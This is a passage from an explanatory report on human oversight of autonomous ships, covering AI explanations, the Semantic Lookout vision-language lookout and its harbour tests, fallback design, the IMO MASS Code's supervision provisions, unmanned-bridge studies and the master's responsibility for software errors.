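Research on AI advice about medical images supports part of this argument. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, and harmed it when only one was right. For instance, people did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many inaccuracies. A wrong explanation can therefore be useful when the advice is also wrong, presumably because it helps people notice the error.

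The half-mile error is one of these favourable cases, because both the proposed turn and the distance given as a reason are wrong. But people judging a medical image can check the explanation against the image. A remote operator who has only the fused track has nothing to check the distance against, and so cannot tell that it is false. The display that Jose and colleagues tested had no live camera view and lacked the radar plotting tools that navigators expect. They suggest this may be why the officers were unsure they had enough information. It also means the officers could not have used the explanations as this reply recommends.

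*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* reports more encouraging results. In the experiment, 30 people diagnosed anomalies with the help of an AI of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. The researchers measured performance by correct diagnoses and time taken, and participants performed better with explanations. They also reported more trust in the AI and more confidence in their own answers.

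This counts in favour of explanations, but people may have made more correct diagnoses either by rejecting more of the AI's bad recommendations or by accepting more of its good ones. Accepting more good recommendations would also help on a ship, because it would mean fewer needless interventions, but it would not show that the supervisor had become better at catching the AI's errors. More trust and confidence would be welcome only if the system were accurate, and would otherwise be dangerous.

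Östman, Franke and Svenson have studied textual explanations and human performance in maritime surveillance, in exploratory work for a conference in Stockholm in November 2025. Surveillance differs somewhat from supervising a ship, because the watcher looks for anomalies and doesn't have to decide within minutes whether to let a manoeuvre go ahead. The missing experiment on collision avoidance would give officers the half-mile error with and without an explanation, and with and without a raw radar picture. If the reply is right, explanations should help the officers who have the radar picture and may well harm those who don't.

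### Explanations on demand

If explanations take time to read and simple encounters don't need them, the system should show them only when the supervisor asks. Jose and colleagues propose this as future work, after their officers disagreed about when explanations should appear. Three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system offer a first alternative that the supervisor could change. They asked for alternatives with different passing distances. One thought reductions in speed were unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other.

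Supervisors should be able to choose the alternative manoeuvre that the system compares with its plan. To ask "why not 30 degrees?", they must already have thought about what the ship should do, which makes it harder to drift into accepting whatever the system proposes. Software developers are similarly advised to form a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. If the alternative is instead fixed and obviously worse, the system's plan will always look good.

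*Captains don't navigate with a keyboard* (2024), which draws on a two-year project to develop AI decision support for navigation, concludes that the common principles for making AI output explainable apply only partly when people decide under time pressure. An officer with 20 minutes could compare three or four alternatives, but with only one minute the officer should probably be looking at the other ship, and a menu of questions would be a distraction.

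Explanations on demand also help only if the supervisor suspects that something is wrong, and a plan based on false data can look perfectly reasonable. The second officer of the Royal Majesty believed that his ship was on track until minutes before it ran aground, so he would have had little reason to ask for an explanation. It therefore seems better to always show the most checkable part of the reason, such as the expected passing distance and the sensor used to calculate it, next to the planned track, and to give the comparisons only on request. Even with this display, the supervisor has to check the distance against something outside the system.

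## A vision-language model as an additional lookout

A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in words, could help a supervisor check the ship's autonomous system against the view outside. In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* proposed using one to monitor a ship's camera feed for hazards that ordinary software fails to interpret. Researchers at NTNU, Stanford and the chipmaker NVIDIA built the proposed system, Semantic Lookout, and tried it on a 5-metre research boat.

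### Detecting an object without recognising the danger

Ordinary obstacle detectors learn to recognize a fixed list of object types. WaterScenes, a public dataset of 54,120 images, labels seven: ship, vessel, boat, kayak, pier, buoy and sailor. A detector trained on these labels might correctly report a burning boat as "boat", in the right position, and the ship would then pass it at the usual distance. Kim and Yoo (2025) point out in *Structured Prompt-Based Vision–Language Reasoning for Risk Assessment and Navigation Decisions* that most such datasets record each object's type and position, but not what danger it poses or how to respond.

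A diver's flag is even harder to handle. The blue and white flag means that people are underwater nearby and other vessels should keep well clear. The detector may register only the buoy carrying the flag, and the divers don't appear on radar or camera. A remote operator who looked at the camera picture and recognized the flag could correct the error, but the automation would give no sign of it.

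### From the alert to the joystick

Semantic Lookout starts with a fast check for anything unusual. Once every one or two seconds, a vision-language model describes the camera image in one sentence. Software converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and compares it with the embeddings of 1,000 ordinary scenes. If **e** is the new embedding and **e**ᵢ one of the ordinary ones, the anomaly score is:

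s = 1 − maxᵢ [ (**e**·**e**ᵢ) / (|**e**||**e**ᵢ|) ]

The expression in brackets is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The system raises an alert if s exceeds 0.2375, meaning that even the closest ordinary scene is not very similar to the current one.

A second, usually slower, model then chooses a manoeuvre. It receives one still image from the forward camera and a page of instructions, but no radar, chart or earlier images. Another program has already marked which parts of the image are water and drawn up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths on it. That program discards any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of something else. The model must return a path number, or 0 to hold position. It must also add three phrases of at most 15 words each on what is in view, why it matters and what to do. It can't create a path or change the voyage plan. If the output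 is late or garbled, or no path is left, the boat holds position and the system notifies the operations centre.

These restrictions keep the boat away from the quay but do little to protect divers, because they still allow it to cross the water above them. If the model misclassifies the flag as an ordinary buoy, nothing else in the system rules out a path directly over the divers.

The operator sees an alert banner and the model's phrases on one screen, and the boat's position and path on a map below. Meanwhile the boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot. The operator can take over at any time by moving the joystick, which blends the two commands:

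τ = (1 − α)τₘ + (0.5 + 0.5α)τₕ

Here τₘ is the machine's command, τₕ is the operator's, and α rises from 0 to 1 during the takeover. At the operator's first touch, the machine's command has full weight and the operator's has half. The weights are equal a third of the way through, and by the end only the operator's command counts. An operator whose command directly opposes the machine's therefore doesn't override it immediately. But the operator doesn't have to switch off a mode first, a step the crew of the Manawanui failed to take.

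### Forty harbour scenes

The researchers tested the models' choice of manoeuvre on 40 images from a sheltered harbour, ten for each of four hazards. The diver's flags and people in the water were real. An image generator added the fires and the warning signs, which may have made them easier to recognise. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.5 and a robotics model) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1). All date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the scores below probably understate what a system built now could do.

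The first test measured understanding. GPT-5 compared each model's phrases with a short description written by people and gave a score from 0 to 1, with half the score for naming the hazard. GPT-5 itself scored highest, at 0.87, but took 30 seconds at its medium setting and 59 at its high one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Using GPT-5 as the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models somewhat, although it wasn't told which company's model it was scoring.

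The second test measured agreement with human opinion. At least 11 people marked the paths they considered acceptable in each image, and a path counted as acceptable if 60 percent of them marked it. The researchers compared the models with simple rules that don't use the image, such as always holding position or always taking the path furthest to starboard. The table shows GPT-5 at its low setting, which did best overall and took about 17 seconds. Each of its choices is the majority vote of three answers.

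| Hazard (10 scenes each) | Understanding score, GPT-5 | Acceptable choices, GPT-5 | Acceptable, always hold position | Acceptable, always go to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.97 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Warning sign | 0.98 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Person in the water | 0.92 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Diver's flag | 0.51 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| All 40 scenes | 0.85 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

GPT-5 beat both rules overall, but with only 40 scenes, its lead over the starboard rule could be due to chance. In the two categories where a life was most directly at risk, always going to starboard matched human opinion more often than any model did. The models often mistook the flag, or a distant swimmer, for a buoy or clutter. Some still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so their answers could sound sensible to an operator even though they had missed the hazard.

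Understanding the scene was also not enough to choose a good path. GPT-4.1 described the scenes almost as well as GPT-5, but only 18 of its choices were acceptable. In every category, its results match those of always holding position, so it probably chose to hold position nearly every time. The instructions did tell the models to do this when uncertain.

*MARINER* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a much larger set of photographs that includes ship fires, collisions and groundings. On questions about a vessel's condition, such as whether it was sailing normally or on fire, GPT-4.1 was right 86 percent of the time and human experts 92 percent. On questions about where objects were relative to each other, no model got more than 35 percent right, while the experts got nearly all of them right. These models also date from 2025 or earlier.

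A simpler design, in which the model names the hazard and a fixed rule chooses the manoeuvre, might therefore work just as well. Holding position for fires and signs, and going to starboard for flags and swimmers, would have given 27 acceptable choices, the same as GPT-5. This comparison favours the rules, because they were chosen after the results were known and the model is assumed to name every hazard correctly. GPT-5 also chose one of the paths that people liked best in 19 scenes, compared with 13 for the fixed rules.

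### Moving away from a fire, and a trial on the water

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers calculated whether the chosen path would take the boat further from the flames. After a minute at 1 knot, GPT-5's choices would have taken the boat 3.5 metres further away on average, while keeping the original course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. One scene, in which the boat moved 19.5 metres further away, accounts for more than half of that average gain. The calculation starts with the boat already on its chosen path, so it leaves out the time the model takes to answer.

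The researchers then ran the system on the water five times, with a diver's flag on a buoy. They raised the alert by hand, so the trial did not test whether the system would have noticed the flag. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In the run the paper describes in detail, it identified the flag and sent the boat up the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. Five people, three of whom had never driven a boat, each took control and brought the boat to a dock without a collision.

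This trial shows that the parts work together on a real boat, but it provides little evidence about whether supervisors catch errors. Staff told participants beforehand that they would need to take over, and brought each one to the controls after the manoeuvre had begun. In interviews, several said they had not fully understood whether the automation was acting or only making a suggestion. They found the text too long and often overlooked the map while watching the camera view.

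### Does it correct errors or add them?

The system could correct an error that the rest of the automation can't represent, but only if it first raises an alert. In a separate test, the fast check flagged all ten images with artificial hazards, such as a dock on fire or floating containers. However, a check that catches only 74 percent of such hazards would still catch all ten about one time in 20. The hazards were also conspicuous, whereas the one-sentence description might leave out something like a small signal flag. The scene would then seem ordinary, and the second model would never receive the image.

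The check also flagged about 4 percent of 100 ordinary images. At one image every one or two seconds, that would be 72 to 144 false detections an hour. Successive images look alike, so these detections would cluster into fewer separate alerts, but a supervisor might still get several an hour on a watch with no real hazard. Each alert would take the boat off its route or stop it until somebody cleared the alert. Requiring several suspicious images in a row would reduce the number of false alerts but would delay each alert by a few seconds.

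If the model misses a hazard, the ship is no worse off than it would be without the model, unless the supervisor has come to rely on it and watches the camera less. But a bad manoeuvre after a correct alert introduces a new error. GPT-5's choice of manoeuvre was unacceptable in 13 of the 40 scenes, and the model had no information about a ship coming up from behind.

In clear weather, a camera lookout can back up a collision avoidance system that relies on radar and AIS. But every stage of Semantic Lookout uses the forward camera, and the remote operator depends on cameras too, so fog could blind both at once. In November 2026, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* still judged this kind of reasoning insufficient in poor visibility.

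Semantic Lookout sends its images to models in the cloud, so the connection is another shared weakness. Kim and Yoo designed their system for a small computer on board, and it gives the model the detector's list of objects along with the image. The system classified scenes as safe or dangerous with 86.1 percent accuracy and recommended the right action 76.3 percent of the time. Neither figure measures how many dangerous scenes it missed.

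#### Using one model to check another

A second model could check the first one's answer. Guan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterVideoQA*, built a system that answers questions about short videos from the water, which, unlike still images, show movement. One model proposes an answer, and another grades it against the relevant navigation rules and can send it back. The grader receives the question, the answer and the rules, but not the video. It can therefore catch an answer that breaks a rule, but not one that applies the right rule to a vessel the first model has misidentified. The versions they timed took about 10 to 20 seconds per answer.

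Route checking differs because the evidence is already in the chart. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten freely downloadable models on images of nautical charts. One task was to list what a straight path crosses, which is what the officers of the Ovit needed to know. The models had substantial difficulty recognising chart symbols and working out their spatial relationships. Pyo and colleagues computed the correct answers from the data behind the charts, and ordinary route-checking software like the Ovit's can do the same. A vision-language model would be more useful where only a scanned chart exists.

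### Buying time, and when stopping is dangerous

A cautious manoeuvre can help even if the model's assessment of the hazard is incomplete, because it gives the supervisor more time to understand it. Unlike the crew of the Manawanui, a supervisor whose ship is already moving slowly away from the danger can find out what is happening before acting.

The gain depends heavily on how soon the ship slows down. Suppose that NTNU's ferry is moving at 3 knots and is 20 seconds from a burning boat that lies still. If it could drop to 1 knot instantly, it would need 60 seconds to get there, and people in the ferry experiment did far better with 60 seconds than with 20. If it slows only after the model has answered, d seconds later, the time until it reaches the boat is:

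d + 3(20 − d) = 60 − 2d

A model that answers in 7 seconds leaves the operator 46 seconds, and one that takes 17 leaves only 26. With the 30-second delay of the water trial, the ferry would hit the boat before the answer arrived. The researchers' tests avoided this problem by assuming that the boat started from rest. The researchers recommend using a model that answers in under 10 seconds and consulting slower ones when there is time. Where it is safe, the ship could also slow down as soon as the alert sounds and stay at low speed until the model answers.

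But slowing down isn't always safe. The people who judged the harbour scenes found holding position acceptable in only one of the ten scenes with a diver's flag. A boat holds position by running its propellers, which is dangerous near a swimmer, and a burning vessel can drift towards a ship that has stopped. The research boat can stay in one place using its four swivelling thrusters, but a cargo ship with an ordinary rudder steers badly at low speed, so wind or current may push it aground. The ship may also have a duty to stand on, which normally rules out slowing down.

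This makes it risky to use the same fallback for every failure. Semantic Lookout has the ship hold position whenever the model fails to answer, which is reasonable in a sheltered harbour but could leave a larger ship stopped in a busy channel. An operator could instead choose a fallback for each stretch of the route before the voyage, such as holding position in the harbour basin but continuing slowly along the channel.

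## The international code for autonomous ships

Regulators now expect a ship's fallback plans to be decided before it sails. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted resolution MSC.595(111), the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). One of the code's objectives is to require human oversight and control of a ship's autonomous functions. The code describes what supervisors should be able to do, but it sets no standard for how often they must succeed.

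### Which ships it covers, and when it becomes binding

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume, although governments may apply the code to smaller ships. The code does not cover warships, government ships on non-commercial service or high-speed cargo craft.

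The code also excludes most of the vessels described earlier. The survey craft Reach Remote 1 is too small, NTNU's ferry is small and carries passengers, and *Yara Birkeland* sails only in Norwegian waters, while chapter I of SOLAS covers international voyages. These vessels' governments can still use the code as a guide. The tanker Ovit wouldn't count either, because advanced automation alone does not make a ship autonomous. To qualify, a ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces the crew's work.

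The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little, because its human-oversight duties do not apply directly to AI in equipment covered by the EU's marine equipment directive. The Act only requires the European Commission to take those duties into account when setting technical standards for that equipment.

The MASS Code is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" throughout. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a binding version is due for adoption by 1 July 2030 and would come into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that the date was ambitious but kept it.

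Until then, governments and companies are supposed to try out the voluntary code and submit data so regulators can see which provisions need changing. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss how this "experience-building phase" should work. The committee's next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so in early December there was still no agreed form for reporting data. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal for provisions on human-automation interaction until the experience-building phase. The Cook Islands complained that the draft gave too little weight to the human element, but the question it raised was about seafarers' jobs, not supervision.

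### What supervisors should be able to do

Under the code, everyone who manages an autonomous ship's operation, on board or ashore, should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. They should always be ready to take over an autonomous function without putting the task at risk, and should have "ample time" and enough information to gain situation awareness first.

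Like the COLREGs, IMO's code does not specify how long "ample time" is. A company seeking approval for its ship has to choose a figure, in minutes or seconds, and then persuade the government of the country where the ship is registered (the flag state) that this gives supervisors enough time.

The chapter on software adds that operators should be able to check the accuracy of the system's output at any time, using "timely indicators of task status". In the earlier example of the half-mile position error, such an indicator would correctly show that the system was tracking the other ship and had planned a turn, but it wouldn't reveal the error. The code also calls for accurate data at the remote control station, but this doesn't help an operator who can't tell when the data are inaccurate.

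Software should also be transparent and explainable in all its decision-making. The stated purpose is for the relevant personnel to understand the technology and how it was developed, and for others to be able to audit its data sources and design procedures. A company could probably meet this requirement with good documentation and training, without showing a supervisor why the ship is about to turn. It isn't clear how much leaving out that explanation would matter, because an explanation can also make a plan based on false data look more reasonable.

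### Errors inside the operational envelope

Every ship under the code needs an operational envelope, which describes the ship's capabilities and limitations. The envelope covers the area of operation, the weather, the traffic, and the division of work between people and software. IMO's definitions distinguish several states. The examples in the table are invented.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
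| Degraded | Something departs from normal and could lead to a fallback state | One of two radars fails |
| Fallback | A predefined state for when the ship cannot stay within its envelope | The wind exceeds the limit and the ship waits in open water |
| Unsafe | A system is outside the envelope without being in a fallback state, or exceeds its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident if nobody corrects it | The wind exceeds the limit and the ship carries on |

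A ship may need more than one fallback state, depending on the risk, and none of them should itself create an intolerable risk. On this basis, a government could reject a design that stops the ship after every failure, regardless of where the ship is.

The scheme suits limits that the ship can measure. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design range, and a wind gauge can show when the wind is too strong. No comparable instrument can detect a position that is wrong but plausible. With the half-mile error, the weather is fine, the traffic is light and every sensor appears to work, so nothing triggers a fallback state. The situation might still meet the definition of an unsafe state, but nobody could tell until they found the error.

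Alerts have the same limitation, because the system would have to detect its own mistake to raise an alert about it. The code's examples include a ship entering a fallback state or failing to enter one, an equipment failure that affects operations, and a critical system about to leave its design range. Such an alert would have covered the lost GPS signal on the Royal Majesty. Designers should also keep alerts few and give enough information for the operator to understand the consequences, which might have helped the officers of the Ovit. But the examples don't include a kayak that the sensors miss or an encounter that the software misreads.

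An independent check could detect it, and the code calls for independent checks elsewhere. The means of confirming a fire should be independent of the means of detecting it, and an independent function or a human operator should be able to supervise the system that monitors the ship's stability. The navigation chapter does not call for an independent check of the traffic picture. A strict government could still demand one under the risk assessment chapter, which covers events that affect several systems at once and recommends mainly independent layers of protection. Faulty data that feed both the collision avoidance system and the supervisor's display fit that description.

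### Taking control

IMO's definition of an override includes taking control from a remote operator as well as from software. For navigation, the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control, and able to give control immediately.

This is one of the more specific provisions on oversight, and it could rule out some designs. Semantic Lookout's joystick might fail the test, because the machine's command fades out only gradually. The bridge of the Manawanui might pass. Its crew didn't know the autopilot was on, but they switched it off within seconds once somebody thought of it.

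The chapter on remote operations partly addresses that difficulty. Under it, remote operators should know which systems they can control and which location has control, and only one location should have control at a time. But a screen that correctly shows "bridge" as the location doesn't show whether a person or the autopilot is steering. The Manawanui case is a reason to display both the location and who or what is steering.

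Even a supervisor who takes control immediately may not correct an error in time, because large ships turn slowly. A supervisor who takes over before understanding the traffic can also make the situation worse, as two officers did in the Storfjorden trial.

### Watches ashore and several ships at once

STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the officer of the watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location such as the chartroom. The MASS Code allows a government to treat a remote operations centre as such a location. IMO reports that one delegation argued before the code's adoption that there was too little experience with these centres to decide this.

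The code is slightly confusing about qualifications. One paragraph states that remote operators should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires, but another states only that governments "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles ashore. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) singles out the second provision as a decision "for the present". Governments may also accept work in a remote operations centre instead of sea service when an operator renews a certificate. Some operators could therefore go years without standing a watch at sea, and would depend on training and drills to keep their skills.

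Watch duties should be arranged so that people stay attentive. Nobody knows how to keep a supervisor attentive through hours of monitoring reliable automation, and the code does not limit how long a supervisor can monitor at a stretch, beyond the usual rules on rest.

The code doesn't limit the number of ships per operator. A centre that runs several ships needs a separate staffing document for each, and an overall watch plan that every flag state concerned must approve. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, a review of the approval "may be necessary". Screens should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

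These procedures at least make somebody consider the question when the number of ships rises. But the officials who approve the plan have very little evidence to guide them, since the NTNU experiment compared only two cases, one ferry and three, and changed the traffic at the same time. Even the code's model for describing a ship's operation gives no number in its example of a traffic limit, which is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles.

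### Evidence that supervisors can do the job

A company seeking approval must submit a plan for testing its systems, including how they respond to faults and incorrect inputs. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates. The company must also describe how tasks are divided in enough detail for the government to evaluate the operators' workload. None of these provisions requires a count of the system errors that operators catch, although a government could ask for one.

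The table suggests a test for each of the three abilities.

| Ability | A test that would show it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret outputs | Ask what is happening while the display is wrong, and score the answers against the true situation | Awareness tests with 34 navigators, without technical failures |
| Verify decisions | Mix sound and faulty manoeuvres, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections | 56 decisions by seven officers |
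| Intervene or override | Plant a fault without an alert, and record whether the ship stays clear of danger | 16 people supervising simulated ferries without a takeover request |

A simulator suits such tests because testers can repeat the same fault safely. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test but does not accept simulation as a replacement for one. This is reasonable, since only a trial at sea can show whether the cameras, the data link and the hull behave as simulated. But a trial at sea will produce few dangerous errors, and a company seems unlikely to use a real ship to stage the 299 bad manoeuvres needed to show a wrong-acceptance rate below 1 percent.

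Logs from ships in service would include overrides that prevented an accident, which accident reports almost always leave out. Under the code, ships should log enough detail to reconstruct their operation, including automated decisions and remote control, and should keep the data for at least 30 days. However, companies are only expected to hand over the data on request, and they could delete it after the 30 days.

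The experience-building phase is an opportunity to collect these records. If companies reported every override, the reason for it and whether it turned out to be necessary, regulators could begin to estimate how often supervisors correct autonomous ships. The figures would still omit harmless errors that nobody noticed.

### An empty bridge in the open ocean

The navigation company Avikus expects the "conditional unmanned bridge" to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the code. The bridge would be empty only in specific low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). In June 2026, Avikus agreed to study the idea for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier with Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and ABS, a classification society that sets and checks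 technical standards for ships. The project is a concept study for now, and the partners plan to publish the results as a technical paper.

Under the code, the low-risk conditions would be part of the ship's operational envelope, with limits on traffic, weather and visibility. The company would also need criteria and a procedure for switching between a staffed and an empty bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that Polaris will use the ship's operating data to set the boundary, taking crew response times into account.

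The study could therefore produce a valuable figure for ample time on one real ship, though its value would depend largely on how Polaris measures it. The response time of an officer already on the bridge is a poor guide to that of an officer asleep in a cabin. A better test would be to call officers to the bridge without notice, at different hours, and check what they understand when they arrive.

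Suppose the ore carrier travels at 12 knots and an officer needs six minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. The table shows how much time the officer then has left to act if the alarm sounds as soon as the system detects the other vessel.

| Vessel ahead | Distance at detection (miles) | Minutes to collision | Minutes left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship approaching head-on at 12 knots | 12 | 30 | 24 |
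| Ship approaching head-on at 12 knots | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Drifting fishing boat | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Drifting fishing boat | 1 | 5 | None |

The first row is the best argument for the idea. Big ships can usually be detected from far away, and the open ocean leaves plenty of room to avoid them. The fishing boat is harder because it may have no AIS and a weak radar echo. Four minutes is not much for a ship of this size, and in the last row the collision happens before the officer is ready, so the ship has to avoid the boat by itself. If the system fails to detect the boat, no alarm will sound and nobody will be on the bridge to see the boat.

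An empty bridge may also conflict with the COLREGs, which require a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. Ships under the code should comply with them. The code allows a remote operations centre to count as part of the bridge for watchkeeping but does not extend this to an officer's cabin, and the partners' announcement doesn't mention having one. Without a remote operations centre, the flag state would have to accept cameras and microphones as the lookout and an officer on call as the watch. ABS's part in the study includes identifying gaps between the concept and current rules, and this looks like one of the largest gaps.

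### Goals instead of numbers

Much of the code sets goals and leaves companies to show how they meet them. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the marine engineering institute's group on autonomous ships, calls this approach sensible. Autonomous vessels range from small survey craft to large ships, and the technology is changing too fast for rules that depend on particular technical solutions.

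The same reasoning applies to supervision. A minute is a long time on an 8-metre ferry but not on an ore carrier, so a single required response time would be too lax for the ferry or needlessly strict for the ore carrier. A limit on ships per operator would have a similar flaw, because three ships in mid-ocean may be easier to watch than one in the Dover Strait. Any figure would also have been partly a guess, because so little evidence was available in 2026, and companies might have treated compliance as proof of safety.

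The drawback is that a ship can satisfy the code without anyone knowing how reliable its supervisor is. Talbot acknowledges that engineers still have considerable work to do between receiving a requirement and showing that a system meets it. He also warns that the industry could fragment if every operator, supplier and regulator interprets the code separately. Separate interpretations would make the results of supervision tests hard to compare. Owners can also choose where to register their ships, so they may prefer a government that asks for less evidence.

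The code's general benchmark is that autonomous ships should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. But nobody has measured how often conventional crews correct their automation, so this benchmark also gives remote operators no known correction rate to match.

As a compromise, the code could require every company to state its own figures without setting the numbers itself. These would include figures such as how much time a supervisor will have, how many ships each supervisor will watch, and what share of planted errors supervisors caught in tests. Companies should also have to report needless interventions. Regulators could then compare companies and reject weak results. This would fit the code's current approach, because IMO already describes the part containing the oversight provisions as prescriptive.

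### When the master could not have corrected the error

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and in every mode. The master may be ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is, as would be the case on the ore carrier. A ship can have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each should have enough time to understand the situation before taking command. The code doesn't limit how many ships one master can be responsible for, and the committee saw no need for separate provisions on delegating the master's duties.

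The master of a ship that navigates itself is responsible for its software's decisions, and may have no way to see its errors. Masters of conventional ships are also responsible for decisions made while they sleep, but they leave a qualified officer on the bridge. They can train and question that officer, and say when they want to be called.

Suppose that a master ashore sees only the fused track in the half-mile example, and the two ships collide. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of responsibility that are useful here:

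- **Causal:** the master's failure to turn was one cause of the collision, because a turn would have prevented it. If the error had come to light only when no manoeuvre could help, even this would not be true.
- **Role:** keeping the ship safe was the master's job.
- **Legal liability:** this depends on the applicable law. If it requires reasonable care, a master who did what any competent master would have done has a good defence. If the duty is absolute, that defence fails.
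- **Moral:** blame normally requires knowledge and control, and the master had no knowledge of the error.

So the master can be responsible for the ship without deserving blame for the collision. Porter and colleagues argue that people should be able to carry out the duties of their role with the abilities and support they have. They give having to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly as an example of an unrealistic duty. Under a similar principle in the MASS Code, remote operators should not have any duty they can't carry out safely and effectively from ashore. If the display could not reveal the error, correcting it was an unrealistic duty, and investigators should look at the designer who chose the display, the company that used it and the government that approved it. The software cannot be blamed, because no legal system treats it as a person.

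One government wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships. If the owner were strictly liable, victims could receive compensation without having to show that the master did anything wrong. The preamble that IMO adopted does not mention liability.

The ample-time provision may give the master some protection, because it implies that somebody else has to provide the time and information. But the code doesn't define ample time, so a court would have to decide how much was enough after the accident, when the warning signs would look clearer than they did on the day. Test results from before the accident would be a fairer guide. If nine out of ten supervisors had missed the same error on the same display, the master would have a strong defence, and the company would have to explain why it kept the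 display.
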